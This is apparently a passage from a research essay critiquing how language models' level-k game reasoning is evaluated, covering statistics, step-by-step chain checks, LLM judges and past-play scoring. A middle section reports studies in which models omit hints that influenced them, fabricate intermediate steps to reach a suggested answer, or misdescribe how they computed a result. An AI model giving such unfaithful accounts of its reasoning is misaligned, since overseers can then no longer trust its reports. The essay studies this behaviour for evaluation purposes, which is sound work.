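Zhang and Sarkar therefore also use a *cluster bootstrap*. They group the trials into cells by game, condition and depth. They then draw whole cells at random, with replacement, recalculate the accuracy, and repeat this 2,000 times to see how much it varies. For individual models, the resulting intervals are a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals. When all four models are pooled, they are 7.6 times as wide.

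A formula in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a sense of what this means. The *design effect* is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (trials per group - 1),

where ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. An interval that is 4.1 times as wide has a variance about 17 times as large. With 20 trials per group, ρ comes to about 0.83, so the models gave mostly consistent results on each prompt. At that rate, 180 Ring trials contain about as much information as 11 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, because the factor of 4.1 comes from all the games and conditions together.

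The same formula may explain why the pooled interval widens most. Pooling four models puts 80 trials in each cell instead of 20, and the design effect grows with the number of trials per cell. Zhang and Sarkar say that the pooled sample covers the most cells, but pooling doesn't add cells.

If the same factor applied to Sonnet's Ring score, its interval would run from roughly 12 to 70 percent. Even that might be too narrow, because the Ring has nine groups and, according to GYROval, standard corrections for grouped data tend to understate uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50.

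The right interval depends on what is being predicted. Zhang and Sarkar tested every depth from 1 to 9, so an interval of 12 to 70 percent is far too wide for predicting how Sonnet would answer the same nine prompts again. But nobody needs that prediction for its own sake. For predicting how Sonnet would handle other games with wraps, nine prompts from one game are very little evidence, and repeating them would hardly help. A better use of the 180 trials would be to test 20 different ring games, with one trial at each of nine depths in each game.

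### Tests on newer models

As far as I can tell, nobody had published a replication of the stated-depth test on newer or stronger models by early October 2026. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* tested GPT-5 against computer opponents at levels 0 to 2 in rock-paper-scissors, but the model had to infer the level from the opponent's moves.

*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-5 without stating a depth. Fifty copies of the model decided whether to join a project at an announced cost, and the project was worth more to each copy if others joined. The equilibrium number of participants depends on the current cost, not on earlier ones. The paper reports that seeing earlier rounds helped the model when the cost had moved steadily in one direction, but helped little when it had jumped around. Liu and colleagues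 interpret this as extrapolation.

Their results are more mixed than that. In the version where the players depended less on each other, the typical gap from equilibrium with no history was 6.7 participants. Adding three earlier rounds reduced it to 0.8 when costs rose and 2.1 when they fell. Of the two orders without a steady trend, one raised it to 7.3 and the other reduced it to 3.3.

You et al. tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on belief stories written so that every layer of belief needed a separate event. When the models were asked to answer directly, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92.0 percent on first-order questions to 32.5 percent on fourth-order ones, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 69.5 to 16.0 percent. People also found the fourth-order questions hard, though they had to answer without rereading the stories.

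DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 86.7 percent in the Ring, with opponents up to level 8, and 14.5 percent on the fourth-order stories. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, since Zhang and Sarkar asked for step-by-step reasoning. But You and colleagues also tried such prompts on the written narratives, and DeepSeek still reached only 23 percent at fourth order. I suspect the task matters more. In the Ring, a model can apply the same comparison at every level and remember only the latest number. In the stories, it has to keep track of who saw what, and a different event determines each layer of belief.

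## Checking the written reasoning step by step

In the Ring, a model can get the correct number by working out each best response, recalling the published sequence or using the formula for the cycle, and the number doesn't show which method it used. A wrong answer can be just as uninformative. For example, a model may answer 20 because it ignored the neighbours or because it responded correctly to a wrong prediction.

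Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and in these games the text often contains a number for each level. An evaluator can use those numbers to see what the model predicted its neighbours would do, check each step and find the first mistake.

### Four measurements from one transcript

Zhang and Sarkar take these measurements from each transcript:

- *Behavioural depth* is the level whose action equals the submitted number.
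- *Verbal depth* is one more than the level whose action equals the number the model expects from its opponent. A player who best-responds to level 4 is at level 5, hence the extra one.
- *Chain length* is how many values the model writes, from the level-0 action up to the opponent's. It should equal the target depth.
- *Per-step consistency* is the share of adjacent values in which the second is a best response to the first.

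If the chain has m values, there are m - 1 adjacent pairs, so

per-step consistency = (pairs that are best responses) / (m - 1).

The table applies these to three invented transcripts at target depth 5.

| | Correct | Extrapolating | One step short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 | 20, 17, 14, 11, 8 | 20, 17, 14, 11 |
| Neighbours expected to choose | 18 | 8 | 11 |
| Submission | 15 | 5 | 18 |
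| Behavioural depth | 5 | none | 4 |
| Verbal depth | 5 | none | 4 |
| Chain length | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Per-step consistency | 4/4 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% | 3/3 = 100% |

The extrapolating model writes the right number of values but makes a bad step from 11 to 8. The model that stops short makes no bad steps but writes too few values. An evaluator needs to measure both chain length and per-step consistency, since either measure alone would give one of these models a perfect score.

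Zhang and Sarkar also check whether the submission is a best response to the stated belief, which tests only the last step of the reasoning. The model that stops short passes this check because 18 is the best response to 11. An extrapolating model would also pass if it worked out the best response to 8 and submitted 20.

### What the models wrote

In the stated-depth condition, the depth the models described (verbal depth) stayed close to the depth they acted on (behavioural depth) at nearly every target depth. Sonnet 4.6's chains were too short but their steps were mostly correct, which is evidence that it was miscounting levels.

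Agreement between the verbal and behavioural depths is weaker evidence than it looks. The two match whenever the model gets the last step right, however it produced the earlier values. In the 50-to-70 game, a model that reaches 60 and then 58 by subtraction has a depth of 6 on both measures. In the Ring, the extrapolating transcript above has neither depth, so the comparison excludes it. So extrapolation of this kind can't lower the agreement in either game.

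Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge a broader version of this problem. Confused transcripts are harder to read and more likely to end in a wrong answer, so excluding the unreadable ones inflates agreement. If a share r of transcripts yields both depths, and the two depths agree in a share g of those, agreement across all transcripts could be as low as r × g. With r at 90 percent and g at 98 percent, this lower bound is about 88 percent. Evaluators should report both r and g.

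Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured a similar effect. They changed a value in an arithmetic problem and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. For GLM-5.3, counting only problems that the model had first answered correctly raised the success rate by 7.4 percentage points over 1,000 tasks. The gap was positive for all four models they tested. Its size is

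gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where A is 1 if the answer changes as it should and C is 1 if the original answer was correct. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to occur together. The same identity applies to Zhang and Sarkar's exclusions if A marks agreement between the two depths and C marks a readable transcript.

### A judge that copies numbers

Zhang and Sarkar used Claude Opus 4.8 to extract the values. They gave it the rules of the game and the model's reasoning, but not the opponent's description, the target depth or the submitted action. They told it to copy what the text stated, without inferring anything or checking whether it was correct, and to support every value with an exact quotation. A program then checked that each quotation appeared in the transcript, and separate code calculated the depths.

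This design makes it hard for the judge to invent a number or adjust its reading to fit the answer. But a matching quotation shows only that the words are in the text, not that the judge understood them correctly. Suppose a model correctly compares its options against 11 and writes "8 + 10 = 18, which is worse than 20". Here 8 is an action the model rejects and 18 is the payoff from that action, although 18 is also the correct level-4 action. If the judge includes the 8 in the chain, a correct step will look like extrapolation.

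Zhang and Sarkar used a single judge, Opus, which belongs to the same model family as Sonnet. The judge copies values instead of rating quality, so it has little opportunity to favour Sonnet, but Zhang and Sarkar accept that some bias is possible. Pan and Pan cite a 2026 study by Young in which changing the classifier reversed model rankings on identical transcripts. Using a second judge from another developer, and having people check a sample, would show how much the results depend on Opus.

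Which text the judge reads also matters. Zhang and Sarkar gave it both the reasoning channel and the visible text written before submission. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases, across 12 open-weight models, in which a misleading hint influenced the model. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning channel, so a judge that read only the visible answer would have missed the acknowledgment.

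### How economists code messages

In 2014, the economists Burchardi and Penczynski introduced a similar method for studying people. Players form teams of two, and each sends their partner a suggested choice and a message arguing for it before seeing the partner's message. The message is the only way to influence the partner, so players have a reason to explain their reasoning.

*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 72 students. Two coders first read each message without the suggested choice and recorded the lowest level consistent with it. They then saw the choice and recorded the highest level consistent with both. They could leave a level blank. The coders worked separately, then settled their disagreements.

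One of the games, a rearranged 11–20 game, shows how misleading a choice can be. The boxes were numbered from 19 down to 11, left to right, followed by 20. A player won the bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. Starting from 20, level 1 chooses 11, level 2 chooses 12, and level 9 chooses 19. Of the 72 students, 47 suggested 19 or 20. Yet among the 58 whose messages and choices gave the coders an upper limit on their level, nobody was above level 2. Many wanted a safe payoff, and some who chose 19 weren't reasoning about the other team at all.

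Coders can't always determine a student's level of reasoning from messages either. In the two-thirds guessing game, they could set both a lower and an upper limit on the level for 56 students, but the two limits matched for only 28. Levels coded from messages had a correlation of about 0.26 between the two games, while choices had almost none. This suggests messages measure something more stable, but the correlation wasn't significant at the 5 percent level.

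I think evaluators of language models should use the same two limits. Suppose a model works out 68, adds that "each level subtracts 2" and submits 52. The answer is consistent with nine best responses, but the text shows the model working out only one, so reporting a range of 1 to 9 is more honest than reporting 9.

Jin (2025) points out in *Does level-k behavior imply level-k thinking?* that a low level can also have more than one cause. A person may stop at level 2 because they can't go further or because they expect others to stop at level 1. Jin compared simultaneous ring games with sequential versions, in which playing at the same level takes one more step of reasoning. More than half of the level-2 and level-3 players Jin tested had reached the limit of their ability. For a model, stating the opponent's level in the prompt removes much of this ambiguity, provided the model understands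 the description.

### The steps that matter are the wraps

In the linear games, a chain of reasoning that subtracts the same amount at each level gets a perfect score for per-step consistency. In Zhang and Sarkar's constructed sample, where "each level subtracts 2", all five adjacent pairs are best responses, so the score is 100 percent. But the last four pairs would look the same if the player had stopped considering the payoffs after the first pair.

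The Nash demand game doesn't help, although its pattern breaks at level 10. The deepest opponent is level 9, so the break appears only in the model's submission, not in the chain.

That leaves the wraps in the Ring, where the best response to 11, 12 or 13 is to go up by 7. Zhang and Sarkar present each model's per-step consistency with all the games combined, which hides most of the information about wraps. A model that extrapolated in every trial would score 100 percent in the three linear games and lower in the Ring, where only its first three steps are right. Its combined score would be 100 percent up to target depth 4, 94 percent at depth 5 and 84 percent at depth 9. A model can therefore get a high combined score without ever making a correct wrap.

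An evaluator should report the wraps separately:

wrap consistency = (correct steps from 11, 12 or 13) / (all steps from 11, 12 or 13).

The extrapolating transcript above scores 0 out of 1 on this measure, and the correct one scores 1 out of 1. The chain that stops short has no wrap, but the model's submission of 18 is a correct reply to 11, and adding the submission to the chain would count that step too. With submissions included, a model that made no mistakes would produce 180 wraps among the 900 steps in its 180 Ring trials.

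Zhang and Sarkar don't report wrap consistency, but they say their released logs contain the full text and the judge's quotations for every trial, so an evaluator could calculate it from those. The evaluator should also report how many transcripts reached a wrap, since a model that often gets lost early could still score well on the few wraps it reaches.

A correct wrap rules out that the model is only repeating a constant step, but the model could still be relying on recall or using the cycle's formula. Written payoffs are better evidence. If the model correctly compares the payoffs of 8, 18 and 20 at the first wrap, it has given the reason for going up. Zhang and Sarkar's judge already extracts payoff calculations, so an evaluator could count the wraps that come with a correct comparison.

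### Whether the text reflects the computation

All of these measures assess the written reasoning, but a model may have reached its answer some other way. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by arranging multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. Models followed the pattern and wrote explanations that never mentioned it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues placed an answer in the prompt as a hint and looked at cases where the model adopted it. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

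Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning explains an answer only if it meets four conditions. Changing a step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, the text should include every important cause, and the steps should be valid. Per-step consistency tests only the last of these. A model that remembers that level 9 chooses 13 could write a flawless chain leading to 13 that has nothing to do with how it found the number.

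"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two cases in which a model's written reasoning did not match how it reached its answer. When a prompt suggested that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, the model worked backwards and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce it. In the other case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what such numbers add to, but said it had used ordinary column addition with carrying.

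In *Position* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues object to calling a model's written steps a "reasoning trace". They argue that the name encourages people to treat the steps as a view of the model's thinking.

The opposing view is that models need the text for hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. These findings are compatible if a model needs the text for only some questions. A model probably doesn't need to write anything to find the reply to 20 in the Ring, but it may well need to at depth 9.

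The hint studies mostly show that models leave out things that influenced them. That is a serious problem for detecting recall, since a model that remembers the sequence may never mention it. The studies don't settle whether the numbers in a model's written reasoning affect its answer. Zhang and Sarkar claim only that the stated beliefs and actions are consistent, and to show more they would have to alter the reasoning.

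### Testing whether the answer depends on the steps

The evaluator can cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces this test to early work that also inserted mistakes into Claude models' reasoning and paraphrased it. If a model at target depth 9 in the Ring can still answer 13 after writing only 20, 17 and 14, it doesn't need the rest of the chain.

Cutting the text short is useful even in the 50-to-70 game. A model that extrapolates can answer correctly after 70 and 68, while one that relies on every step should get the right answer only near the end. But a model forced to answer early may resort to subtraction it wouldn't otherwise use, so a correct early answer shows only that a shortcut was available, not that the model normally takes it.

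Changing one value in the written chain is a more direct test. *Project Ariadne* (2026) formalises this as replacing one step and having the model regenerate everything after it. Suppose the target depth is 6, so the full chain is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and the answer is 12. The evaluator changes the 11 to 12 and lets the model continue.

| What the model does next | Values it writes | Submission |
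|---|---|---|
| Best-responds to the changed value | 19, 16 | 13 |
| Keeps subtracting 3 | 9, 6 | 3 |
| Notices the error and corrects it | 11, 18, 15 | 12 |
| Already has an answer and ignores the chain | varies | 12 |

A submission of 13 is good evidence that the model used the changed value. A submission of 12 is ambiguous unless the model openly corrects the error, so the evaluator also has to read the continuation.

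Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, and Barez and colleagues warn that this alone can change the model's behaviour. A paraphrase that keeps every value is a useful control, and *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes a prompt for producing one. If the paraphrase changes the answer as often as altering a number does, the test gives little evidence that the model used that number.

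Pan and Pan avoid this difficulty by changing the problem and letting the model write its own reasoning. In the Ring, the evaluator could add a rule that every level-3 player must choose 12. The correct answer at target depth 6 is again 13. As a control, a rule that every level-3 player must choose 11 should change nothing. I would start with this version because it also works on models whose reasoning an evaluator can't edit. It shows that the answer follows the payoffs and the new rule, but it doesn't show that the model needed the numbers it wrote.

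The evaluator can test whether the model needs written steps by forbidding them. If the model still answers correctly at depth 9, it doesn't need them, although it may use them when it can. If its accuracy falls, the model may have been using the steps to do the calculation, or it may just have needed more processing before it answered. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler such as a row of dots. The evaluator should therefore compare the model's accuracy with written steps, with filler of the same length, and with an immediate answer.

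Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is a poor substitute, because the two also differ in training. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared the two kinds of model on tests about what characters in stories believe. Reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse on another, and worse in most of the comparisons on a third.

### Looking inside a model during a game

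*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) provides the closest evidence from inside a model. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds. It played 50 games against each of five kinds of opponent: one always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one copied the model's last move, and one cooperated until the model defected and then defected forever.

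After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers stopped the text and asked which opponent the model was facing and what it would do. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. The table compares these probabilities before the reasoning starts and after it ends.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after | Probability of the best action, before → after |
|---|---|---|
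| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| Copies the last move | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 |

Against the opponent that always defected, the model could usually identify the opponent at once but didn't favour the best action until it had written its reasoning. Against the copying opponent, reasoning made its play worse. In 94.6 percent of the rounds where its final identification of the opponent was wrong, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier.

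The model's belief about the opponent usually settled first, while its choice of action kept changing until near the end of the text. The researchers also removed sentences one at a time and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences shifted. Removing some sentences, including summaries of the opponent's past moves, had large effects. For this model and game, the text wasn't just an explanation written after the decision.

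The written reasoning was also incomplete. The researchers used a method that translates activity in the model's intermediate layers into the words that activity makes more likely. In 70.6 percent of rounds, words related to punishment appeared in this translation but never in the written reasoning. In one round, words about exploitation appeared in the translation 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote about being exploited.

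These results are only indirect evidence about level-k games. They come from one fairly small model, and identifying a fixed opponent from its past moves differs from working out a chain of best responses. The researchers also read the internal activity without changing it, so they can't show that the unwritten ideas influenced the choice.

In the Ring, an experimenter could give the model two versions of the same chain, one with 11 at level 3 and the other with 12, and copy the internal activity at the 12 into the run that contains the 11. If the model's next number then changes from 18 to 19, the model is using its internal representation of the level-3 value to work out the next best response. If the number changes from 8 to 9, the model is using the value only to subtract 3.

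## Tests that show the model past play

Outside an experiment, players rarely learn how many levels deep an opponent reasons, so they have to judge from the opponent's past choices. Zhang and Sarkar imitate this in the *past-play condition*, which they call "inductive". The model gets the rules and a tool that returns 30 of the opponent's choices from earlier games against other players. The prompt doesn't mention levels, best responses or the opponent's beliefs. The model submits one number, which is scored as in the stated-depth condition.

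A program generates the records. A level-k opponent expects a(k-1), as before, but it sometimes chooses something other than the best response, and it makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. If u(s) is the payoff from choosing s against a(k-1), the probability of choosing s is proportional to

exp(λ × (u(s) - lowest payoff) / (highest payoff - lowest payoff)).

The *precision* λ controls how closely the records cluster on the best response. In the all-pay auction, for example, a level-5 opponent expects a bid of 4, so bidding 5 would earn it 7, bidding 6 would earn it 6, and the worst bid, 3, would lose it 3. With λ at 10, the opponent bids 5 about 63 percent of the time, 6 about 23 percent and 7 about 9 percent. With λ at 3, it bids 5 26 percent of the time, and with λ at 1, 14 percent, barely more often than it bids 6.

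Zhang and Sarkar tested λ = 1, 3 and 10. At 1 and 3, accuracy fell and the models' stated beliefs no longer matched the depth of their actions. Their main results use λ = 10, where they consider the opponent's level reliably recoverable. The first four rows of this table show the percentage of answers they scored as exactly right. The last two rows are baselines I calculated from the formula.

| Player | 50-to-70 game | Ring 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand |
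|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 90.5 | 64.4 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.0 | 65.6 | 14.0 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 80.5 | 55.0 | 18.0 | 0.5 |
| Replies to the opponent's commonest choice | 90 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Maximises expected payoff | 80 | 44 | 10 | 0 |

### One best response is enough

A high score in this condition is not evidence of deep reasoning, because the model can usually answer correctly by finding the best reply to the opponent's most common number. In the 50-to-70 game, a level-8 opponent chooses 54 in about 84 percent of its recorded plays, and the correct answer would be the same even if it had no strategic reason for choosing 54.

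In the 50-to-70 game, Sonnet scored 49 percent when the prompt stated the opponent's depth and 81 percent when it showed past play, presumably because the model no longer had to count levels.

The opponent's level therefore has little effect on how hard the question is. A question with target depth 9 requires no more best responses than one with target depth 3, and the two differ mainly in the number that fills the list.

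### When the scored answer is not the best answer

The more surprising results are the very low scores in the auction and the Nash demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models become much less accurate when they have to infer the opponent's depth from past play. But Zhang and Sarkar score each answer against the best response to the opponent's *intended* choice, and the opponent often chooses something else.

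Suppose the 30 records from the level-5 bidder contain 19 fives, 7 sixes, 3 sevens and an eight, which is close to what the formula predicts. The prize is 12, and a tie pays 6. A bid of 6 wins against the 19 fives and ties with the 7 sixes, so it earns (19 × 12 + 7 × 6) / 30 = 9 on average, or 3 after subtracting the bid. A bid of 7 wins 26 times and ties 3 times, so it earns 11 on average, or 4 after subtracting the bid, but the scorer counts 7 as an error and 6 as correct.

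The next table shows the same comparison for level-5 opponents in all four games, using the formula's probabilities instead of a particular sample. Expected payoffs are in brackets.

| Game | Commonest choice | Share of records | Scored as correct | Pays most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-to-70 game | 60 | 93% | 58 (80.4) | 58 (80.4) |
| Ring 11–20 | 15 | 74% | 12 (19.4) | 20 (20.0) |
| All-pay auction | 5 | 63% | 6 (3.0) | 7 (3.9) |
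| Nash demand | 15 | 49% | 14 (5.5) | 12 (8.4) |

In the Nash demand game, a player who demands 14 gets almost nothing unless the opponent demands at least 15, which happens only about half the time. A player who demands 12 gets slightly less when the opponent demands 15, but also does well when the opponent demands 13 or 14.

I repeated this for every opponent level to get the last row of the accuracy table. A player who always maximised expected payoff would be scored correct at eight of the ten target depths in the 50-to-70 game, four of nine in the Ring, one of ten in the auction and none in Nash demand. The models' scores fall across the games in the same order. In the auction, the expected-payoff player would be within one level of the target 90 percent of the time, and the models were within one level in 77.5 to 89.5 percent of trials.

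These calculations are mine and need checking. They use the formula's probabilities, but each model saw one set of 30 draws, the same in all 20 repetitions of a condition. The best answer to those draws could differ from the one I calculated, especially in the Ring, where the top two answers are often less than a point apart. That may be why the models scored above the expected-payoff baseline there. Zhang and Sarkar released the sampled histories, so anyone can calculate the exact figures.

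A model that counted one level too many would also bid 7 in the auction, but in the Nash demand game it would demand 13, which would be scored as a miss by one level. The models were within one level in at most 6 percent of Nash demand trials. Miscounting therefore can't explain both results, while maximising expected payoff explains both fairly well.

The same check changes how I read the errors at the two ends of the range. At target depth 1, the program draws the level-0 opponent's records uniformly at random, but the scored answer is still the reply to the level-0 action. Against random demands in the Nash demand game, the scored answer of 19 earns about 1.7, while a demand of 10 earns 9. In the auction, the scored bid is 1, although a bid of 10 earns the most, and the scorer would record that bid as ten levels of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar report that the models go several steps too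 far at this depth, but they also warn that level 0 means something different in the two conditions, so accuracy at target depth 1 isn't comparable between them.

At target depth 10 in the 50-to-70 game, the opponent usually chooses 52 and the scored answer is 50. In 64 of 80 trials the models submitted 70 instead, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 default. But 70 pays 70 for certain, while 50 pays 50 plus a bonus of 24 whenever the opponent really does choose 52. For 50 to come out ahead, at least 26 of the 30 records would have to be 52, and the formula predicts about 23. On the formula's probabilities, 50 pays 68.3. (A choice of 68 does slightly better than either, at about 70.2, because the opponent sometimes chooses 70 or 69.)

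Zhang and Sarkar partly recognise the issue. When a model describes its belief as a spread of possible actions, their consistency check tests whether the submission maximises expected payoff under that spread. A model that bids 7 can therefore pass the consistency check and still count as inaccurate.

The low scores aren't evidence that the models failed to understand their opponents. I wouldn't say the models played well, though, because that would require their actual submissions to be close to the best answer for each sample, and similar totals don't prove that.

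### Reasoning about the opponent's mind

Zhang and Sarkar also looked for explicit statements that the opponent was thinking about the model's choice, such as a remark that the opponent expects a certain number. All four models had higher accuracy scores in trials with such statements.

| Model | Accuracy without a statement | Accuracy with one | Share of trials with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 10.4% | 21.4% | 65.7% |
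| Gemma 4 31B | 15.7% | 20.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 12.4% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3% | 40.3% | 6.0% |

The table shows only a correlation between this kind of reasoning and accuracy, although Zhang and Sarkar say the reasoning "substantially improves overall performance". It combines four games in which accuracy ranges from under 3 percent to about 90 percent, so a model that made more of these statements in the 50-to-70 game than in the Nash demand game would show the same pattern even if the statements had no effect on accuracy.

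They also say that the better models make such statements more often. Weighting the two accuracy columns by how often each model made each kind of statement gives Sonnet an overall accuracy of about 21 percent and the other three between 17 and 18 percent. Sonnet made by far the fewest statements.

The scoring may produce part of the correlation. A model that treats the bidder as a level-5 player who occasionally slips will bid 6 in reply to 5, which the scorer accepts. One that takes the records at face value will bid 7, which earns more on average but is marked wrong. Thinking about the opponent's reasoning could therefore raise a model's score while lowering its payoff.

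To test whether such reasoning helps, an evaluator has to prompt for it in only some trials, chosen at random. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* made a comparison of this kind by asking models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. In one of its games, the model plays an employee who works or shirks while a computer-controlled employer decides whether to inspect. The extra instruction raised the average payoff of all three models tested with and without it.

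Better predictions don't seem to explain all of that gain. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff per round rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less than half the time. DeepSeek improved too, though its predictions were no better than chance. Without the instruction, DeepSeek had shirked in nearly every round, which the employer could exploit. I suspect the instruction helped partly by making the models vary their choices.

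### Prediction and play can come apart

A model that can predict its opponent's moves may still fail to respond well to them. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, tested the two abilities separately by having models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8 percent of the time but chose each of the three actions about equally often.

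Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often is the game's equilibrium and protects a player against any opponent. Against a partner who always plays rock, however, it only breaks even on average, while paper wins every round. Riemer and colleagues measure this shortfall as *regret*, the payoff of the best possible play minus the payoff the model received. Llama's regret was 0.97 per round, where a win is worth 1.

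A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse. Its regret was only 0.07, but it predicted its partner's move correctly only 64 percent of the time when asked. An evaluator who measured only predictions would wrongly conclude that the first model played better, and one who measured only payoffs could wrongly infer that the second was good at predicting its partner's moves. These models are old, so I would rely on the distinction rather than the numbers.

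### Trends and jumps in past prices

Liu and colleagues, in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, also tested models on past play. In their project game, each of the 50 agents has a private value v between 0 and 49. An agent that stays out gets nothing, and one that joins gets

v + β × (number who join) - cost.

The strength of interdependence, β, is 0.25 or 0.75. In the weaker case, when the cost is 34.99, the 20 agents with values of 30 or more join in equilibrium. The agent with a value of 30 then gets 30 + 5 - 34.99, just above zero. An agent with a value of 29 would lose money by joining them.

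Liu and colleagues ran the same six costs in different orders. The cost rose steadily in one order and fell steadily in another. In the "converging" order, it alternated between high and low values that drew closer together (49.99, 12.49, 42.49, 19.99, 34.99, 27.49), and the "diverging" order reversed that list. Earlier rounds don't affect the equilibrium, so the order shouldn't matter if the agents reason from the rules. If they extrapolate, history should help most when the cost follows a trend.

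The table shows GPT-5's typical distance from the equilibrium number of participants when β was 0.25.

| Order of costs | No history | Three earlier rounds shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Converging jumps | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| Diverging jumps | 17.2 | 3.3 |

Liu and colleagues base their case for extrapolation mainly on the converging jumps. With the longest history, the gap there was still 6.5, barely below the 6.7 in a separate baseline without history.

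The diverging jumps don't fit that explanation. They have no steady trend either, yet history reduced the gap more for them than for any other order. The converging order also improved by more than half compared with its runs without history.

The four figures in the column without history should be about equal, because an agent that sees no earlier rounds gets the same six costs whatever order they come in. Instead, they range from 6.2 to 17.2. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it is hard to know how much of the contrast in the other column comes from the history.

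With β at 0.75, their case is somewhat stronger. Three rounds of history reduced the gap from 17.2 to 6.4 when costs fell and from 11.1 to 5.6 when they rose, but only from 18.7 to 14.2 with the converging jumps. The model again did better with the diverging order than a pure trend-follower should, with a gap of 8.8 after three rounds of history, compared with 14.0 in the separate baseline. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Plus. At the weaker setting, three rounds of history slightly widened that model's gap when costs fell, from 10.0 to 11.0, and narrowed it with the diverging jumps, from 16.3 to 11.9.

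Each earlier round in these histories pairs a cost with a number of participants, and the prompt announces the current cost. An agent can use two or three such pairs, in any order, to estimate how participation falls as cost rises. This is still a statistical method, but it doesn't depend on a trend over time, so changing the order of the rounds is a poor way to detect it.

Using the history can also be rational. Following the equilibrium is the right choice only if the other agents follow it too, and without history GPT-5's copies didn't. Suppose the cost is 34.99 and earlier rounds suggest that 30 agents will join instead of 20. Joining is then worthwhile for any agent with a value above 34.99 - 7.5 = 27.49, so agents with values of 28 and 29 should join too. When β is 0.75, the cost that gives an equilibrium of 20 participants is 44.99, and if 30 are expected, every agent with a value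 of 23 or more should join.

An agent that ignores this evidence and plays the equilibrium looks like a perfect reasoner on Liu and colleagues' measure but earns less than it could. The experiment shows that the history a model sees affects how close its play comes to equilibrium, but not whether the model used that history to extrapolate or to respond to the other players' behavior.

### Opponents that react

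Both of those tests use a fixed record of the opponent's past choices. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* had players face a program that adapts to them. Each block was 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program at level 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt to the language models included the last 10 rounds.

GPT-5 scored higher than the human players and DeepSeek against all three opponents, and only its results improved as the opponent became more sophisticated. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as -1, its average score rose by about 0.06 per level of opponent sophistication, while the human average fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek to predict the opponent's move made its decline less steep but didn't significantly change its overall score.

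This is good evidence that GPT-5 adapts, because a fixed habit that beats one of these programs is unlikely to beat the others. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found this with older models, using two programs with simple rules. The first repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its last one. The second kept its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one beats. Six language models beat the first by an average of 4.5 wins and lost to the second by 6.4, while people beat both. DeepSeek-R1 finished 7 wins ahead of one program and about 20 behind the other, so a test with only one of them would have been badly misleading.

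The comparison with humans in the rock-paper-scissors study calls for some caution because people and GPT-5 played under different conditions. People had three seconds per move and no written record of earlier rounds, while GPT-5 had a record and no time limit. People also played all three opponents in turn, whereas each GPT-5 run faced only one. The researchers combined three runs into one "participant", so GPT-5 never had to notice that its opponent had changed.

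### What fitted models can separate

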